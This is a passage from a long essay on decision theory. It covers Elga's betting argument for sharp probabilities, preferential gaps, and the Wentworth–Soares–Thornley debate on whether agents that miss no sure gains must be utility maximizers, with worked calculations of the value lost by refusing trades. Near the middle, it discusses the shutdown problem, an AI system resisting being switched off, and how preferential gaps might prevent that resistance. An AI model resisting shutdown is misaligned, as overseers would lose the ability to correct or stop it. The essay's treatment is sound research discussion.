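Elga then looks for a rule that forbids refusing both bets but lets an agent with imprecise probabilities decline just one, and he finds fault with every candidate. One rule has her bet as if her probability were the midpoint of her range, here 45%. She would then put a value of exactly $45 on a ticket that pays $100 if it rains, and it is strange for her evidence to support an exact price if it can't support an exact probability. Another rule narrows her range when she acts, so after refusing Bet A she has a range of 60% to 80% and accepts Bet B. But by the same rule, putting on a rain poncho would make her more confident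 that it will rain.

She could also plan to accept Bet B when she refuses Bet A, or she could regard refusing both as irrational even though each refusal is rational. Elga answers both proposals with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. Accepting Bet B will win her $15 or lose her $10, whether she has just refused Bet A or was never offered it. So rationality can't require her to accept Bet B in one situation and leave it optional in the other. Elga thinks that if Sally doesn't mind breaking her plans, a rule against breaking them is no more plausible than a rule against breaking mirrors.

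Sally's case also matters for someone who refuses bets out of habit. Once she has turned down Bet A, she can no longer be certain of the $5, even if she then realizes what she has missed, because Bet B on its own is an ordinary gamble. To get the sure gain, she has to break her habit at the first bet.

Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga assumes too much about what rationality requires. On their view, an agent should make the best decision she can at the time, and it doesn't help her to hear that another completed sequence would have been better. They also deny that she must make the same decision about Bet B whatever she did about Bet A. The point about timing would be stronger if she could see the better sequence only afterwards, but in Elga's case she can see it before her first choice.

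Sarah Moss has proposed a different decision theory, in which an agent with imprecise probabilities identifies with one of the probability functions in her set and acts on it, but may later change her mind and identify with another. Someone who sticks with the same function will take at least one of the bets, so someone who refuses both must have changed her mind in between. This seems a fair description of how people dither, but the person who dithers still misses the sure gain.

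### Looking ahead to the second bet

Elga's original paper counted the worst-case rule among those that can allow an agent to refuse both bets. Elga (2012) withdrew this claim in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*. He credited an email correspondence with Seidenfeld and a manuscript by Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich that made the point independently.

The cautious agent refuses both bets only if she judges each one separately. But she knows that Bet B is coming, so she can use backward induction, as the candidate did in the dean's office. Mahtani works out the lowest expected value of each choice she could face at Bet B.

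| What she did about Bet A | If she accepts Bet B | If she refuses Bet B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted it | $5 | −$5 |
| Refused it | −$7.50 | $0 |

She will accept Bet B if she has accepted Bet A, because $5 is better than −$5, and refuse it otherwise, because $0 is better than −$7.50. At Bet A, she is therefore choosing between $5 and nothing, so she accepts. She follows the same cautious rule throughout, without changing her opinion or relying on a plan she might be tempted to break. Chandler makes the related point, against Elga's reasoning about permissive rules, that the value of accepting one bet depends on what the agent will do about the other.

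Looking ahead doesn't help an agent who follows a permissive rule like Levi's. Mahtani explains that such a rule leaves Bet B optional whether or not the agent took Bet A, so the agent can't work out in advance whether she will take Bet B.

As Elga mentions, the worst-case rule has its own drawback, which is that it sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and offers her a bet that wins $15 if it landed heads and loses $10 if it landed tails. The bet is worth $2.50, so she wants it. Before she accepts, a friend who knows how the coin landed and whether it will rain tomorrow offers to tell her whether the two "match", meaning heads and rain or tails and no rain. If they match, the chance of heads equals the chance of rain, which for her is anything from 10% to 80%. The bet's worst case falls to −$7.50, so she refuses it. If they don't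 match, the chance of heads equals the chance of no rain, which is anything from 20% to 90%. The worst case is then −$5, so she also refuses. Either answer would make her refuse a bet that is now worth $2.50 to her, so she would pay up to $2.50 not to hear it.

Mahtani's broader objection is meant to cover every rule that relies on looking ahead. She argues that an agent with imprecise probabilities will bet unstably, and therefore unpredictably. If the agent can't predict whether she will accept Bet B, she can't base her decision about Bet A on that.

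In this example, though, the prediction needn't be very accurate. Suppose there is a chance q that she accepts Bet A and then fails to accept Bet B. The worst case for accepting Bet A is then 5(1 − q) − 5q, or 5 − 10q dollars, which is above zero if she is more likely than not to follow through. The worst case for refusing Bet A is zero at best. So a cautious agent should still accept Bet A, even with only a rough idea of her own habits.

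### The argument resumes in 2026

In July 2026, Vasco Grilo restarted the debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where people discuss how to do the most good. His post, *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2026), has the same title as Elga's paper and is mostly a summary of it by Anthropic's AI model Claude. Grilo was interested because some people use imprecise probabilities to argue that an impartial altruist has no reason to prefer any action to any other. That argument fails if rational agents must have exact probabilities.

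A commenter named Evan replied with a match between two invented teams, the Snofuls and the Fleertis. Knowing nothing about either team, Evan would refuse a bet on the Snofuls at 2 to 1, but would take it if the same person also offered 2 to 1 on the Fleertis. On this view, an agent who knows that both bets are coming can take A, B, both or neither. She can rule out "neither" without a probability for H, because "both" is better in every case. Evan admitted that this is close to the rule about irrational sequences. Grilo posted an answer in which Claude argued, on Elga's behalf, that Sally's case therefore still applies. Once she has refused Bet A, ruling out "neither" means she must accept a gamble that would have been optional on its own.

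Another commenter, Michael St Jules, avoided this difficulty by focusing on Bet A. Accepting it leaves the agent with both bets or with A alone, and refusing it leaves her with B alone or with neither. Accepting is certainly better if it would lead to both bets and refusing would lead to neither. In every other combination, which choice is better depends on the weather. So she has a reason to accept Bet A and no decisive reason to refuse it.

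Claude's reply, again posted by Grilo, was that the decisive case requires the agent to accept Bet B after accepting Bet A but refuse it after refusing Bet A, even though Bet B changes her winnings by the same amount either way. St Jules dismissed this, complaining that Grilo had set Claude to defend a position rather than assess the arguments fairly. The reply seems too demanding, because if Bet B really is optional, the agent can't rule out treating it differently in the two situations, as the cautious agent in Mahtani's table does. St Jules's argument makes Bet A compulsory when Bet B is sure to follow, but St Jules accepts this and says that Bet A would be optional only if it came alone.

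### With and without warning

Someone who refuses all trades, even when she knows both bets are coming, gives up at least $5 and gets no protection in return, because accepting both can't leave her worse off. She could make one exception and still be unexploitable, by accepting any package of offers that makes her money in every case. Applying this exception takes only arithmetic, so it works equally well whether her probabilities are exact, imprecise or inconsistent.

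The gain is sure only if the agent gets both offers. If she accepts Bet A and the dealer leaves before offering Bet B, she is holding a bet that could lose her $10. Elga stipulates that the second offer will arrive, but in real life she would have some reason to distrust a stranger who promised to lose $5 to her. She is more likely to find a sure gain when two people disagree. For example, one bookmaker might sell the $25 rain ticket for $10 while another across town buys it for $15. Neither bookmaker has to be generous or even know about the other. But an agent who declines every offer without looking at the price will never notice the difference.

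The case against refusing is weaker if she doesn't know that Bet B is coming. She refuses Bet A, then Bet B arrives and she refuses that too, but she never turns down a gain she could see was sure. Evan regards this as the ordinary result of having less information. Claude, in an answer Grilo posted, notes that an agent with an exact probability would never refuse both bets, even with no warning. That is correct. If her probability were 50%, she would accept each bet on its merits and make $5 without having foreseen it.

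But an agent with an exact probability may also take only one bet and lose it. If she thinks the chance of rain is 70%, she refuses Bet A, accepts Bet B and expects to make $7.50. If it rains on only 20% of such days, she will lose an average of $5 each time. An agent who refuses all trades avoids that loss, so whether refusing costs her money depends on how good her estimates would have been and on who is making the offers. If a dealer who has already seen the forecast offers her only one of the two bets, she is probably right to refuse it.

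## Must an agent that misses no gains be a utility maximizer?

Someone who refuses both of Elga's bets is unexploitable but misses a sure gain. So even if Omohundro is right that advanced machines will remove every flaw that others could exploit, they might still pass up sure gains, and then they need not be expected-utility maximizers. To conclude that they will be maximizers, he must also assume that they will take the sure gains open to them. AI researchers disagree about whether they would, and about whether taking those gains would make an agent a maximizer.

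### Peppers and mushrooms

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, once argued about this question with John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher. Soares later wrote up a stylized version of the conversation, which Wentworth said didn't importantly misrepresent him. Wentworth started with a pair of offers.

| Response | Peppers | Mushrooms |
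|---|---|---|
| Accept only one pepper for one mushroom | +1 | −1 |
| Accept only two mushrooms for one pepper | −1 | +2 |
| Accept both | 0 | +1 |
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 |

Nobody can pump a system that refuses both offers, but it ends up a mushroom short of what it could have had. Wentworth calls a system "weakly" efficient if it is immune to pumps, and "strongly" efficient if it also takes guaranteed gains. A system that refuses every trade is only weakly efficient.

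Wentworth thought that markets often lack it too, because a trade goes ahead only if everyone it affects agrees. Suppose a market consists of Alice and Bob. One offer would take a pepper from Alice and give Bob two mushrooms, so Alice refuses. Another would give Alice three peppers and take two mushrooms from Bob, so Bob refuses. Accepting both would have left Bob where he started and given Alice two more peppers. Wentworth concluded that a group of agents doesn't generally act like a single agent.

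Soares replied that people who really wanted peppers would accept both trades, and Alice would then give Bob one of her two extra peppers. Even if they couldn't make side payments, they might both gain by agreeing in advance. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether they get an offer that gives Alice $1,000,000 and costs Bob $1, or the same offer with the names reversed. If they agree beforehand to accept either offer, each can expect to gain almost $500,000.

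Wentworth granted some of this but doubted that it describes real systems. Anything that controls valuable resources tends to become hard to pump, because competitors would otherwise drain it. He saw no equally strong reason for it to take every certain gain, and he pointed out that the pancreas and the thalamus are not going to start trading energy with each other. Soares agreed that many existing systems are even worse at taking certain gains than at avoiding pumps. His prediction was about AI systems powerful enough to end the most dangerous period of AI development, which he expected to take certain gains.

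These positions are compatible because Wentworth was mostly describing what exists and Soares was forecasting what very capable agents would do. But Soares's forecast assumes that the agents can find the gain. Alice and Bob can make their bargain only if they know about both offers, or at least consider them likely enough to plan for.

### Preferential gaps

A single agent can behave like Alice and Bob's market if it has preferential gaps. An agent has a preferential gap between two options if it prefers neither, and still prefers neither when one is slightly improved. In Thornley's example, someone may be unable to rank a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, even after a dollar is added to the egg. This differs from indifference, because a person who is indifferent between two piles of ten one-dollar bills will prefer whichever pile gets an eleventh.

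Gaps can arise when an agent cares about several things and has no exact rate of exchange between them. In another of Thornley's examples, somebody choosing a career cares about love of the work and money. She thinks that love of the work deserves a weight between 0.4 and 0.6, and money the rest. She prefers one career to another only if it scores higher at both ends of this range.

| Career | Love | Money | Score if money counts more | Score if love counts more |
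|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: accountant | 0 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| A+: better-paid accountant | 0 | 11 | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| B: musician | 10 | 0 | 4 | 6 |

She prefers A+ to A because A+ scores higher in both columns. But she has no preference between A and B, or between A+ and B, because the better option in each pair depends on whether money or love counts more.

No utility function can describe her preferences. If having no preference meant having equal utility, then A and B would be equal, and so would A+ and B. That would make A and A+ equal, but she prefers A+. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which Omohundro relied on, applies only to agents whose preferences are complete, meaning they have no gaps.

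Gaps in preferences may be common. *Marginal Utility Matters*, the opening chapter of a 2025 book by the economist Michael Mandler, describes a couple, Jamie and Pat, picking a film. Each claims to be indifferent and asks the other to choose. In standard consumer theory, exact indifference between two options should be rare, but couples have this conversation all the time. Mandler thinks Jamie and Pat can't rank the films.

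### Mandler's defence of the status quo

If the career chooser decides arbitrarily whenever she can't rank her options, she can make herself worse off. Suppose she holds A, the accountant's job. Someone offers her B in exchange for A, and then A−, the same accountant's job at lower pay, in exchange for B. She has no preference between A and B, or between B and A−, so she may accept both offers and end up with A− when she could have kept A.

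In *Economics without Preferences*, Mandler describes an easy way to avoid this danger, which is to keep the status quo whenever the alternative can't be ranked against it. This rule is much narrower than refusing all trades. The career chooser turns down B but accepts A+ if someone offers it directly in exchange for A.

Her choices can look irrational, but the dean can't make money from her. She keeps A when offered B, keeps B when offered A+, and gives up A for A+. An observer who took each choice as a sign of preference would conclude that she prefers A to B, B to A+, and A+ to A, a cycle like the one in the dean's office. The dean can't exploit it because she won't swap A+ for B or B for A, and the only swap she will make, A for A+, is one she actually prefers. Mandler's *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice* (2005) takes its title from this kind of pattern.

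Status quo maintenance may also explain some well-known puzzles about how people trade, such as the endowment effect, in which people ask more for something they own than they would pay to acquire it. Suppose a man knows only that a mug is worth between $4 and $7 to him. If he trades only when he is sure of being better off, he will pay at most $4 for a mug and want at least $7 to part with one. Behavioural economists often attribute such gaps to preferences that change with what people own. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, objects that this treats one person as a different agent for every set of possessions, so nobody can say whether a decision left that person better or worse off. If the preferences are stable but incomplete, keeping the status quo is consistent with self-interest, and there is no reason to expect people to grow out of it.

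Psychologists have taken up the idea. *Choices without preferences* (2025) separates the evaluation of options from "implementation", the policy a person uses to act on preferences that have gaps. On this account, the man with the mug could be following a conservative policy without feeling losses more keenly than gains.

Mandler argues persuasively that such people aren't making a mistake each time they refuse. In *Marginal Utility Matters*, he also makes the stronger claim that an agent who accepts every offer she strictly prefers to her current holding won't end up with anything worse than another trading strategy could have got her. That holds if the better options are open to her whatever she has, but it can fail if an offer depends on what she is holding.

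### The gain she never hears about

Suppose again that the career chooser holds A. Someone offers her B for it, and she declines because she doesn't prefer B. If she had accepted, a second person would have offered her A+ for B. By declining the first trade, she misses the chance to get A+, which she prefers to A.

The swaps are the same as in the previous trap, except that the final job pays more instead of less. Her rule of staying put, which protected her from a pay cut there, makes her miss a raise here. When she gets the first offer, she can't tell the two cases apart because she doesn't know what offers will follow.

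The career chooser also can't see her loss afterwards. She still has exactly what she started with, and even a complete diary of the offers she refused would list only B, which she has no reason to regret refusing. The candidate in the dean's office, by contrast, could discover that something was wrong by checking her purse, and Ruth, who wouldn't sell her bicycle, at least heard Tom's price and could work out what she lost by refusing. This difference matters for the claim that agents will correct their own flaws, because it is hard for an agent to correct a flaw it has no evidence of.

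### The pizza contract

In 2019, Wentworth argued that nothing is wrong with an agent that has preferential gaps and refuses to trade across them. Soares's objections changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and Lorell argue that such an agent can do better by its own preferences if it commits in advance to filling the gaps.

In one example, John and David have to share a pizza, and either can veto a change of topping. Each of them assigns a utility to each topping.

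| Topping | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either. As a pair, they therefore have the same preferences as the career chooser, with mushroom as A, pepperoni as A+ and anchovy as B. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

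Suppose they are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy, and will get just one offer. If they have mushroom, the offer is anchovy. If they have anchovy, it is pepperoni. Before they know which pizza they will start with, they can consider giving up their vetoes.

| Who gives up his veto | Final pizza | David's expected utility | John's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Mushroom or anchovy, 50% each | 2 | 1.5 |
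| Only John | Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Only David | Mushroom or pepperoni, 50% each | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Both | Anchovy or pepperoni, 50% each | 2.5 | 2 |

If both give up their vetoes, David's expected utility rises from 2 to 2.5 and John's from 1.5 to 2. Over a hundred evenings, they would eat about fifty anchovy pizzas either way, but the other fifty would be pepperoni instead of mushroom.

John and David need a binding contract to make this deal, because each is better off keeping his own veto whatever the other does. If they start with mushroom one evening, John would like to back out, because the deal gives him anchovy. In a single agent, John and David stand for two of the agent's concerns, such as money and love of the work, and the contract is a commitment or a change to the agent's own design.

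Whether David gains from the deal depends on the odds. If they start with anchovy 80% of the time and mushroom the other 20%, giving up both vetoes lowers his expected utility from 2.6 to 2.2, because he keeps losing his favourite topping. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomizing part of the contract. John gives up his veto for certain, but David gives up his with a probability of only 25%. The 20% of pizzas that would have been mushroom then become anchovy, and a quarter of the 80% that would have been anchovy become pepperoni. Overall, the share of anchovy stays at 80%, and pepperoni replaces mushroom in the other 20%. David's expected utility rises from 2.6 to 2.8 and John's from 1.2 to 1.4.

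They argue that something similar works whenever an agent prefers one option to another and can't rank a third against either of them. If no such trio exists, the agent's missing preferences behave like ordinary ties, and a utility function can describe the agent. So an agent with this kind of gap always has an incentive to commit, and the incentive disappears only when the agent becomes a utility maximizer. They present this as the core of an argument, not a full proof.

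Another weakness they list is that John and David need similar beliefs about the offers. Suppose David thinks there is an 80% chance of starting with anchovy and John thinks there is an 80% chance of starting with mushroom. A swap from mushroom to anchovy gains David 2 and costs John 1, and a swap from anchovy to pepperoni costs David 1 and gains John 2. By his own estimate, each benefits only if the other is more than twice as likely as he is to give up a veto. No contract of this sort satisfies both, although a side bet about the starting pizza might make a deal possible.

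When a contract is possible, someone could charge John and David a fee for arranging it. This weakens Wentworth's earlier view that competition hurts agents who can be money-pumped but has no comparable effect on those who miss gains. A broker has as much reason to look for people with unused gains from trade as a swindler has to look for people with cyclic preferences. But the broker needs their agreement, and an agent that refuses every trade would refuse the broker's offer too.

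### Taking the gain without filling the gap

Thornley disputes the conclusion. Wentworth and Lorell consider only agents that follow the veto rule and judge each trade by itself. Thornley proposes a different rule, Caprice, under which the agent compares whole sequences of trades. It never follows a sequence if another available one would end in something at least as good by all the agent's standards and better by at least one. It can choose freely among the remaining sequences.

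The table shows where four policies leave an agent that starts with A and knows which offers are coming.

| Policy | Offered A+ for A | Offered B for A, then A− for B | Offered B for A, then A+ for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | A | A | A |
| Trade only for something preferred | A+ | A | A |
| Choose arbitrarily when there is no preference | A+ | A, B or A− | A, B or A+ |
| Caprice | A+ | A or B | B or A+ |

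Caprice avoids the bad ending in the middle case and rules out keeping A in the last one. The gap remains, since the agent may still stop at B instead of going on to A+. Caprice also doesn't require the agent to act against a preference, as Gustafsson complained refusal does, because the plan only settles choices about which the agent had no preference.

Wentworth answered that real agents rarely know which trades they will get. Thornley responded by including the uncertainty in the options. Suppose that taking B gives the career chooser a 50% chance of an offer of A+, and that she would accept that offer 20% of the time. Taking B is then a gamble with a 10% chance of A+ and a 90% chance of B. The gamble scores higher than A if love counts more (5.84 to 4) and lower if money counts more (4.26 to 6). She still has no preference between them, so she can keep A without breaking her rule.

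One reader objected that she is still missing something. If she takes B and accepts A+ whenever it comes, she ends up with either A+, which is better than A, or B, which is not worse than A, so the reader thought she should prefer that plan. Thornley replied that this principle leads to trouble, and illustrated the problem with four options that depend on a coin toss. B+ and B− are slightly better and slightly worse versions of B.

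| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Musician | B | B |
| First gamble | B− | A+ |
| Accountant | A | A |
| Second gamble | A− | B+ |

The musician's job is better than what the first gamble gives on heads and unranked against what it gives on tails, so an agent following the principle prefers the musician's job to the first gamble. By the same reasoning, it prefers the first gamble to the accountant's job, the accountant's job to the second gamble, and the second gamble to the musician's job. The table uses the same coin toss throughout, although the reader suspected that Thornley was changing it between comparisons. So an agent with gaps that tried to take every chance of this kind would acquire cyclic preferences, which money pumps exploit.

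The pizza contract is a harder case for Thornley because John and David get only one offer, so looking ahead to later trades doesn't help. Once they have a mushroom pizza, swapping it for anchovy is neither better nor worse by their shared standards, so Caprice permits them to keep it. Caprice also permits them to keep an anchovy pizza. The gain appears only if they apply Caprice before they know which pizza they will have, to plans that cover both cases. A plan to keep whichever pizza they get is worse for each of them than a plan to swap it, so Caprice forbids the plan to keep it.

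An agent that plans this broadly starts to look like a maximizer. If it can also choose between plans at random, any plan that no other plan beats by all the agent's standards maximizes some fixed weighting of those standards. For example, giving up both vetoes maximizes the sum of John's and David's utilities. The sum is 4.5 if both give up their vetoes, 4 if only one does, and 3.5 if neither does.

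Thornley points out that the agent could choose B over A+ on one occasion and A over B on another, which no single utility function allows. This is true when the agent makes the decisions separately, but Caprice can rule it out when the agent plans them together. Suppose a freelancer takes a music job (B) over a better-paid accounting job (A+) this week, then a worse-paid accounting job (A) over the music job next week. The opposite choices would have given her the same two kinds of work and more money, so Caprice rules out what she did if she plans both weeks together. The more decisions an agent plans at once, the less freedom its gaps leave it, at least where the results add together. *Choices without preferences* describes a policy with a similar effect, called "coherently arbitrary" choice, in which someone might pick a rate of exchange for no particular reason and then stick to it.

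People don't add up careers in this way, because most have only one or two. An agent that makes a few large, unrelated choices can therefore keep the gaps in its preferences without missing a gain it could have foreseen. But an agent that makes thousands of small trades in the same goods probably can't, unless it acts as if it had settled on a price.

### Who notices the missed gain?

Thornley's other reply is that missing A+ gives an agent no reason to change its preferences. If the agent can foresee the later offer of A+, it can follow Caprice and take A+. If it can't, it misses A+ but never learns that A+ was available. Thornley compares this with failing to buy a lottery ticket that, unknown to you, would have won.

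Wentworth and Lorell had partly anticipated this. Their John and David think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, which is odd. It makes more sense if the foresight comes from outside them. A designer might choose a short-sighted agent's preferences before sending it out to trade. Evolution might also shape them, or stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, which adjusts a network in many small steps that improve its score.

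None of these requires the agent to notice anything. Suppose a developer runs a trading program ten thousand times, and in some runs it happens to accept B. The developer can see that those runs often end with A+ and the others end with A. Training that rewards the better result will make the program more likely to accept B, although the program never learns what it was missing. Another reader observed that the same point applies to ordinary money pumps. A short-sighted agent going round a cycle gets something it prefers at every step and may not mind the total loss, but whoever scores its results will mind it.

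This is a good answer to the claim that there is no pressure, but it changes what the argument predicts. Omohundro expected machines to repair themselves, whereas here training repairs them, and only where they miss gains that come up during training.

Filling the gap may not help much even then. Thornley imagines a designer who expects a short-sighted agent to face one of two situations. In one, choosing B over A makes A+ available later. In the other, choosing A over B makes B+ available later. If the two are equally likely, the agent has a 50% chance of missing the improvement whether it always chooses A, always chooses B or tosses a coin. If the first situation has a probability of 60%, the designer can reduce that chance to 40% by making the agent always choose B. To reduce it further, the designer has to give the agent some foresight, and an agent with foresight can use Caprice and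 keep its gap.

A designer may also want the gap to stay. Thornley is interested in gaps because of the shutdown problem, the difficulty of building a capable AI system that won't resist being switched off. If the system were merely indifferent between shutting down now and later, any small advantage to staying on would give it a reason to resist. With a preferential gap, a small advantage makes no difference, so the system has no reason to give anything up to change the odds of shutting down now rather than later. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) uses gaps for a related purpose. In its model, a machine can act at once, do nothing or defer to a human, and it stays undecided and takes no action when it can't rank its options. Deferring is never a dominated choice if the human is rational, but it always is if the human makes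 mistakes and the machine has no uncertainty. A machine that defers anyway in the second case gives up some value in return for human control.

Such a gap could be fragile. Thornley admits that an agent has no obvious reason to defend a gap between two options, because if training gave it a firm preference for one of them, it would then make choices that it doesn't currently regard as worse. He calls this a serious limitation and suggests training agents to value keeping their current pattern of preferences, though he wouldn't want to rely on that. Without some such safeguard, a developer who later trained the agent to earn more from its trades could accidentally remove the gap.

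## How is the value lost by refusing calculated?

The amount an agent loses by refusing to trade affects how hard a developer or competitor will push it to start. When Ruth refused to sell her bicycle, one subtraction gave the value she lost. But a policy covers many offers, some of them harmful, so the calculation has to average over all the offers the agent is likely to get. The models below use invented numbers to illustrate which quantities matter. Measuring how much real countries and people have lost by refusing takes evidence from actual trade.

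### Honest offers and hostile ones

Suppose an agent can't tell honest offers from hostile ones. Each honest offer gains it G dollars, each hostile offer costs it L dollars, and a share q of all offers is hostile. If it accepts everything, its average gain per offer is

(1 − q)G − qL.

If it refuses everything, it gains nothing. So refusing everything beats accepting everything only if qL is greater than (1 − q)G, which is the same as

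q > G / (G + L).

If G is $10 and L is $90, the break-even share of hostile offers is 10%. If only 2% of offers are hostile, an agent that accepts everything makes an average of $8 per offer, which a refuser forgoes. Over 100 offers, the refuser avoids two losses totaling $180 and misses 98 gains totaling $980.

The break-even share of hostile offers depends heavily on how bad the worst offers are. Suppose Ruth gains $15 from an honest offer. If a swindler can take her round the dean's circuit just once, for $60, she should refuse all offers only if more than 20% are hostile. If he can keep going until he has taken a $5,000 salary, the break-even share drops to 0.3%. Limiting what any one dealer can take from her may therefore help her more than being suspicious of dealers in general.

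The hostile share may also depend on the policy. Swindlers look for people who say yes, so if an agent starts accepting everything, far more than 2% of its offers may soon be hostile. In the calculation, the agent should use the share it would face after adopting the policy.

Most agents can tell honest offers from hostile ones at least some of the time. Suppose an agent has a test that rejects 90% of hostile offers but also 20% of honest ones. The table shows its average gain per offer when G is $10 and L is $90.

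| Share of offers that are hostile | Accept everything | Use the test | Refuse everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $8.00 | $7.66 | $0 |
| 10% | $0 | $6.30 | $0 |
| 20% | −$10.00 | $4.60 | $0 |
| 50% | −$40.00 | −$0.50 | $0 |

With the test, refusing everything is the best policy only if more than about 47% of offers are hostile. When 20% are hostile, an agent without the test loses nothing by refusing every offer, but an agent with the test loses $4.60 per offer. So an agent that is better at judging offers loses more by refusing them all. But if only 2% are hostile, the test isn't worth using, because the honest offers it rejects are worth more than the losses it prevents.

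### Demanding a margin

The calculation so far assumes that every honest trade is worth the same amount. In reality, some trades are worth a lot and others hardly anything, so a cautious agent can give up the least valuable ones first by demanding a minimum margin on every trade.

Suppose a seller and a buyer each value an item at between 0 and 1, where 1 is $100, with every value equally likely and neither value depending on the other. Both can benefit from trade whenever the buyer's value is higher, which is true of half of all pairs. The average difference in those pairs is 1/3, so if all of them trade, the average gain over all pairs is 1/6, or about $17.

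Now suppose they trade only if the buyer's value is higher by at least m. This m is the total of the margins the two parties demand, so a margin of 0.1 could mean that Ruth insists on gaining $10 and Tom will settle for anything, or that each insists on $5. A difference of d between their values has a probability density of 1 − d, so the gains that remain are the integral of d(1 − d) from m to 1:

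1/6 − m²/2 + m³/3.

Dividing by the original 1/6 gives the share of the gains they keep:

1 − 3m² + 2m³.

The share of worthwhile trades that still go ahead is (1 − m)², which falls much faster at first.

| Margin | In dollars | Worthwhile trades kept | Gains kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | $10 | 81% | 97% |
| 0.25 | $25 | 56% | 84% |
| 0.5 | $50 | 25% | 50% |
| 1 | $100 | 0% | 0% |

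A $10 margin stops 19 of every 100 worthwhile trades but loses only 3% of the gains, because those trades are worth about $5 each on average. Doubling the margin to $20 nearly quadruples the loss, to about 10%, because it stops almost twice as many trades and they are worth almost twice as much each. An agent that refuses everything is in effect demanding a $100 margin, so it loses the large gains too.

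Giving up that 3% partly protects the agent from its own mistakes. If Ruth sells her bicycle only for at least $10 more than she thinks it is worth, she can undervalue it by up to $10 and still not lose by selling. She may also get a better price if Tom knows she is reluctant to sell.

Requiring a small margin on each trade loses little value only when most of the gains come from trades worth much more than the margin. A share dealer who makes one cent on each of a million shares would lose the whole business by insisting on two cents.

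### Which cycles a margin stops

A margin can also stop a money pump. Suppose the dean's candidate would pay up to $200 to swap contract A for C, up to $150 to swap C for B, and up to $30 to swap B for A. The dean could then charge her up to $380 for each full cycle of swaps.

If she insists on gaining at least $50 from any swap, she won't exchange B for A even for free, so the dean can't complete a lap. In general, a margin blocks a cycle if at least one step in it is worth less than the margin. With a $20 margin, she would still make all three swaps, and the dean could charge her up to $320 a lap.

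Even when the margin blocks the cycle, she can lose money once. With a $50 margin, she would pay up to $150 for C and then up to $100 for B. She would stop there, up to $250 poorer and with a contract she likes less than the one she started with.

The coffee drinker with the sweet tooth loses less, because two of the three swaps in her cycle are worth almost nothing to her. With a margin of a few cents, she won't pay for those two but will still pay to go from one lump to three, a difference she can taste and enjoys. This makes her unexploitable within this cycle, and she loses almost nothing.

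A margin therefore works well against small inconsistencies, but blocking large ones requires the agent to give up much of its gains from trade. If every step of a cycle were worth $50 in a market where values run from $0 to $100, the agent would need a margin of more than $50 to block the cycle and would lose over half of its gains from trade.

### What private information already costs

Two traders who have no fear of swindlers may still lose 16% of their gains because neither knows what the item is worth to the other. They would lose the same share if they had demanded a margin of 0.25.

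In *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, Chatterjee and Samuelson studied a simple form of bargaining in which the buyer and the seller each write down a price without seeing the other's. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the average of the two, and otherwise they don't trade.

Suppose Ruth's bicycle is worth $60 to her, and she knows only that Tom's value for it is between nothing and $100. If Tom wrote his true value, Ruth would expect to gain $4 by writing $60 and about $5.33 by writing $73, because the higher price would more than make up for the greater chance of no sale. Tom has a similar reason to write less than his true value.

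Neither of them has any reason to change strategy if the seller asks for $25 plus two-thirds of her value and the buyer offers $8.33 plus two-thirds of his. Ruth therefore asks for $65. If the bicycle is worth $100 to Tom, he offers $75, and they trade at $70. If it is worth $80 to him, he offers only $61.67, so they don't trade, though they could have gained $20 in total. With these strategies they trade only when his value exceeds hers by at least $25, so they keep 84% of the possible gains.

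No other bargaining procedure would do better in this example. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983) that when the two parties' possible values overlap, no bargaining procedure can bring about every worthwhile trade and no others. The theorem assumes that each party knows only its own value, that either can walk away if it expects to lose, and that nobody else puts in money.

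In the uniform example, the average difference in value among completed trades must be at least 1/2 under any procedure. If every worthwhile trade went ahead, the average would be only 1/3. Excluding all trades with a difference below 1/4 raises the average to exactly 1/2 and loses as little value as possible. An outsider could restore the missing trades with a subsidy, but it would have to be at least 1/6 per pair, which equals the total gains from trade.

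Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, find that fully efficient trade is possible in some cases once they drop the assumption that a person's value for the item doesn't depend on how much money they have.

By the theorem, perfect trade is impossible here, so the loss from refusing is measured against the best achievable trade. If one party refuses everything, the two together lose about $14 per pair, not the $17 they would lose if perfect trade were possible.

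They may also do worse than $14 without refusing. *Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989) describes infinitely many stable pairs of strategies for the same game, of which the 84% result is the best. In a very bad one, sellers always ask for $100 and buyers always offer nothing. Neither side can gain by changing alone, so refusing costs nothing if everyone else is refusing too. People seem to avoid this outcome. *The Sealed Bid Mechanism* reports eight experiments in which subjects captured a large portion of the gains and bid roughly according to Chatterjee and Samuelson's strategies.

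Even very crude trading rules keep much of the value. Suppose the price of a bicycle is always $50, and the two parties can only say yes or no. They trade if the seller's value is below $50 and the buyer's is above it. A quarter of all pairs trade, with an average gain of $50, so this rule keeps 75% of the possible gains. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that the loss from private information need never exceed half of the gains, provided that the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. An agent that buys and sells bicycles only at $50 also can't lose money by trading the same one back and forth.

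Myerson and Satterthwaite also consider a profit-maximizing broker who controls all trade between the two parties. The broker arranges a trade only if the buyer values the good at least $50 more than the seller does. This yields half the gains of perfect trade, and the broker takes half of that. The traders are left with a quarter of the gains of perfect trade, which is still more than they would get by refusing to deal with the broker.

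### Traders that bid at random

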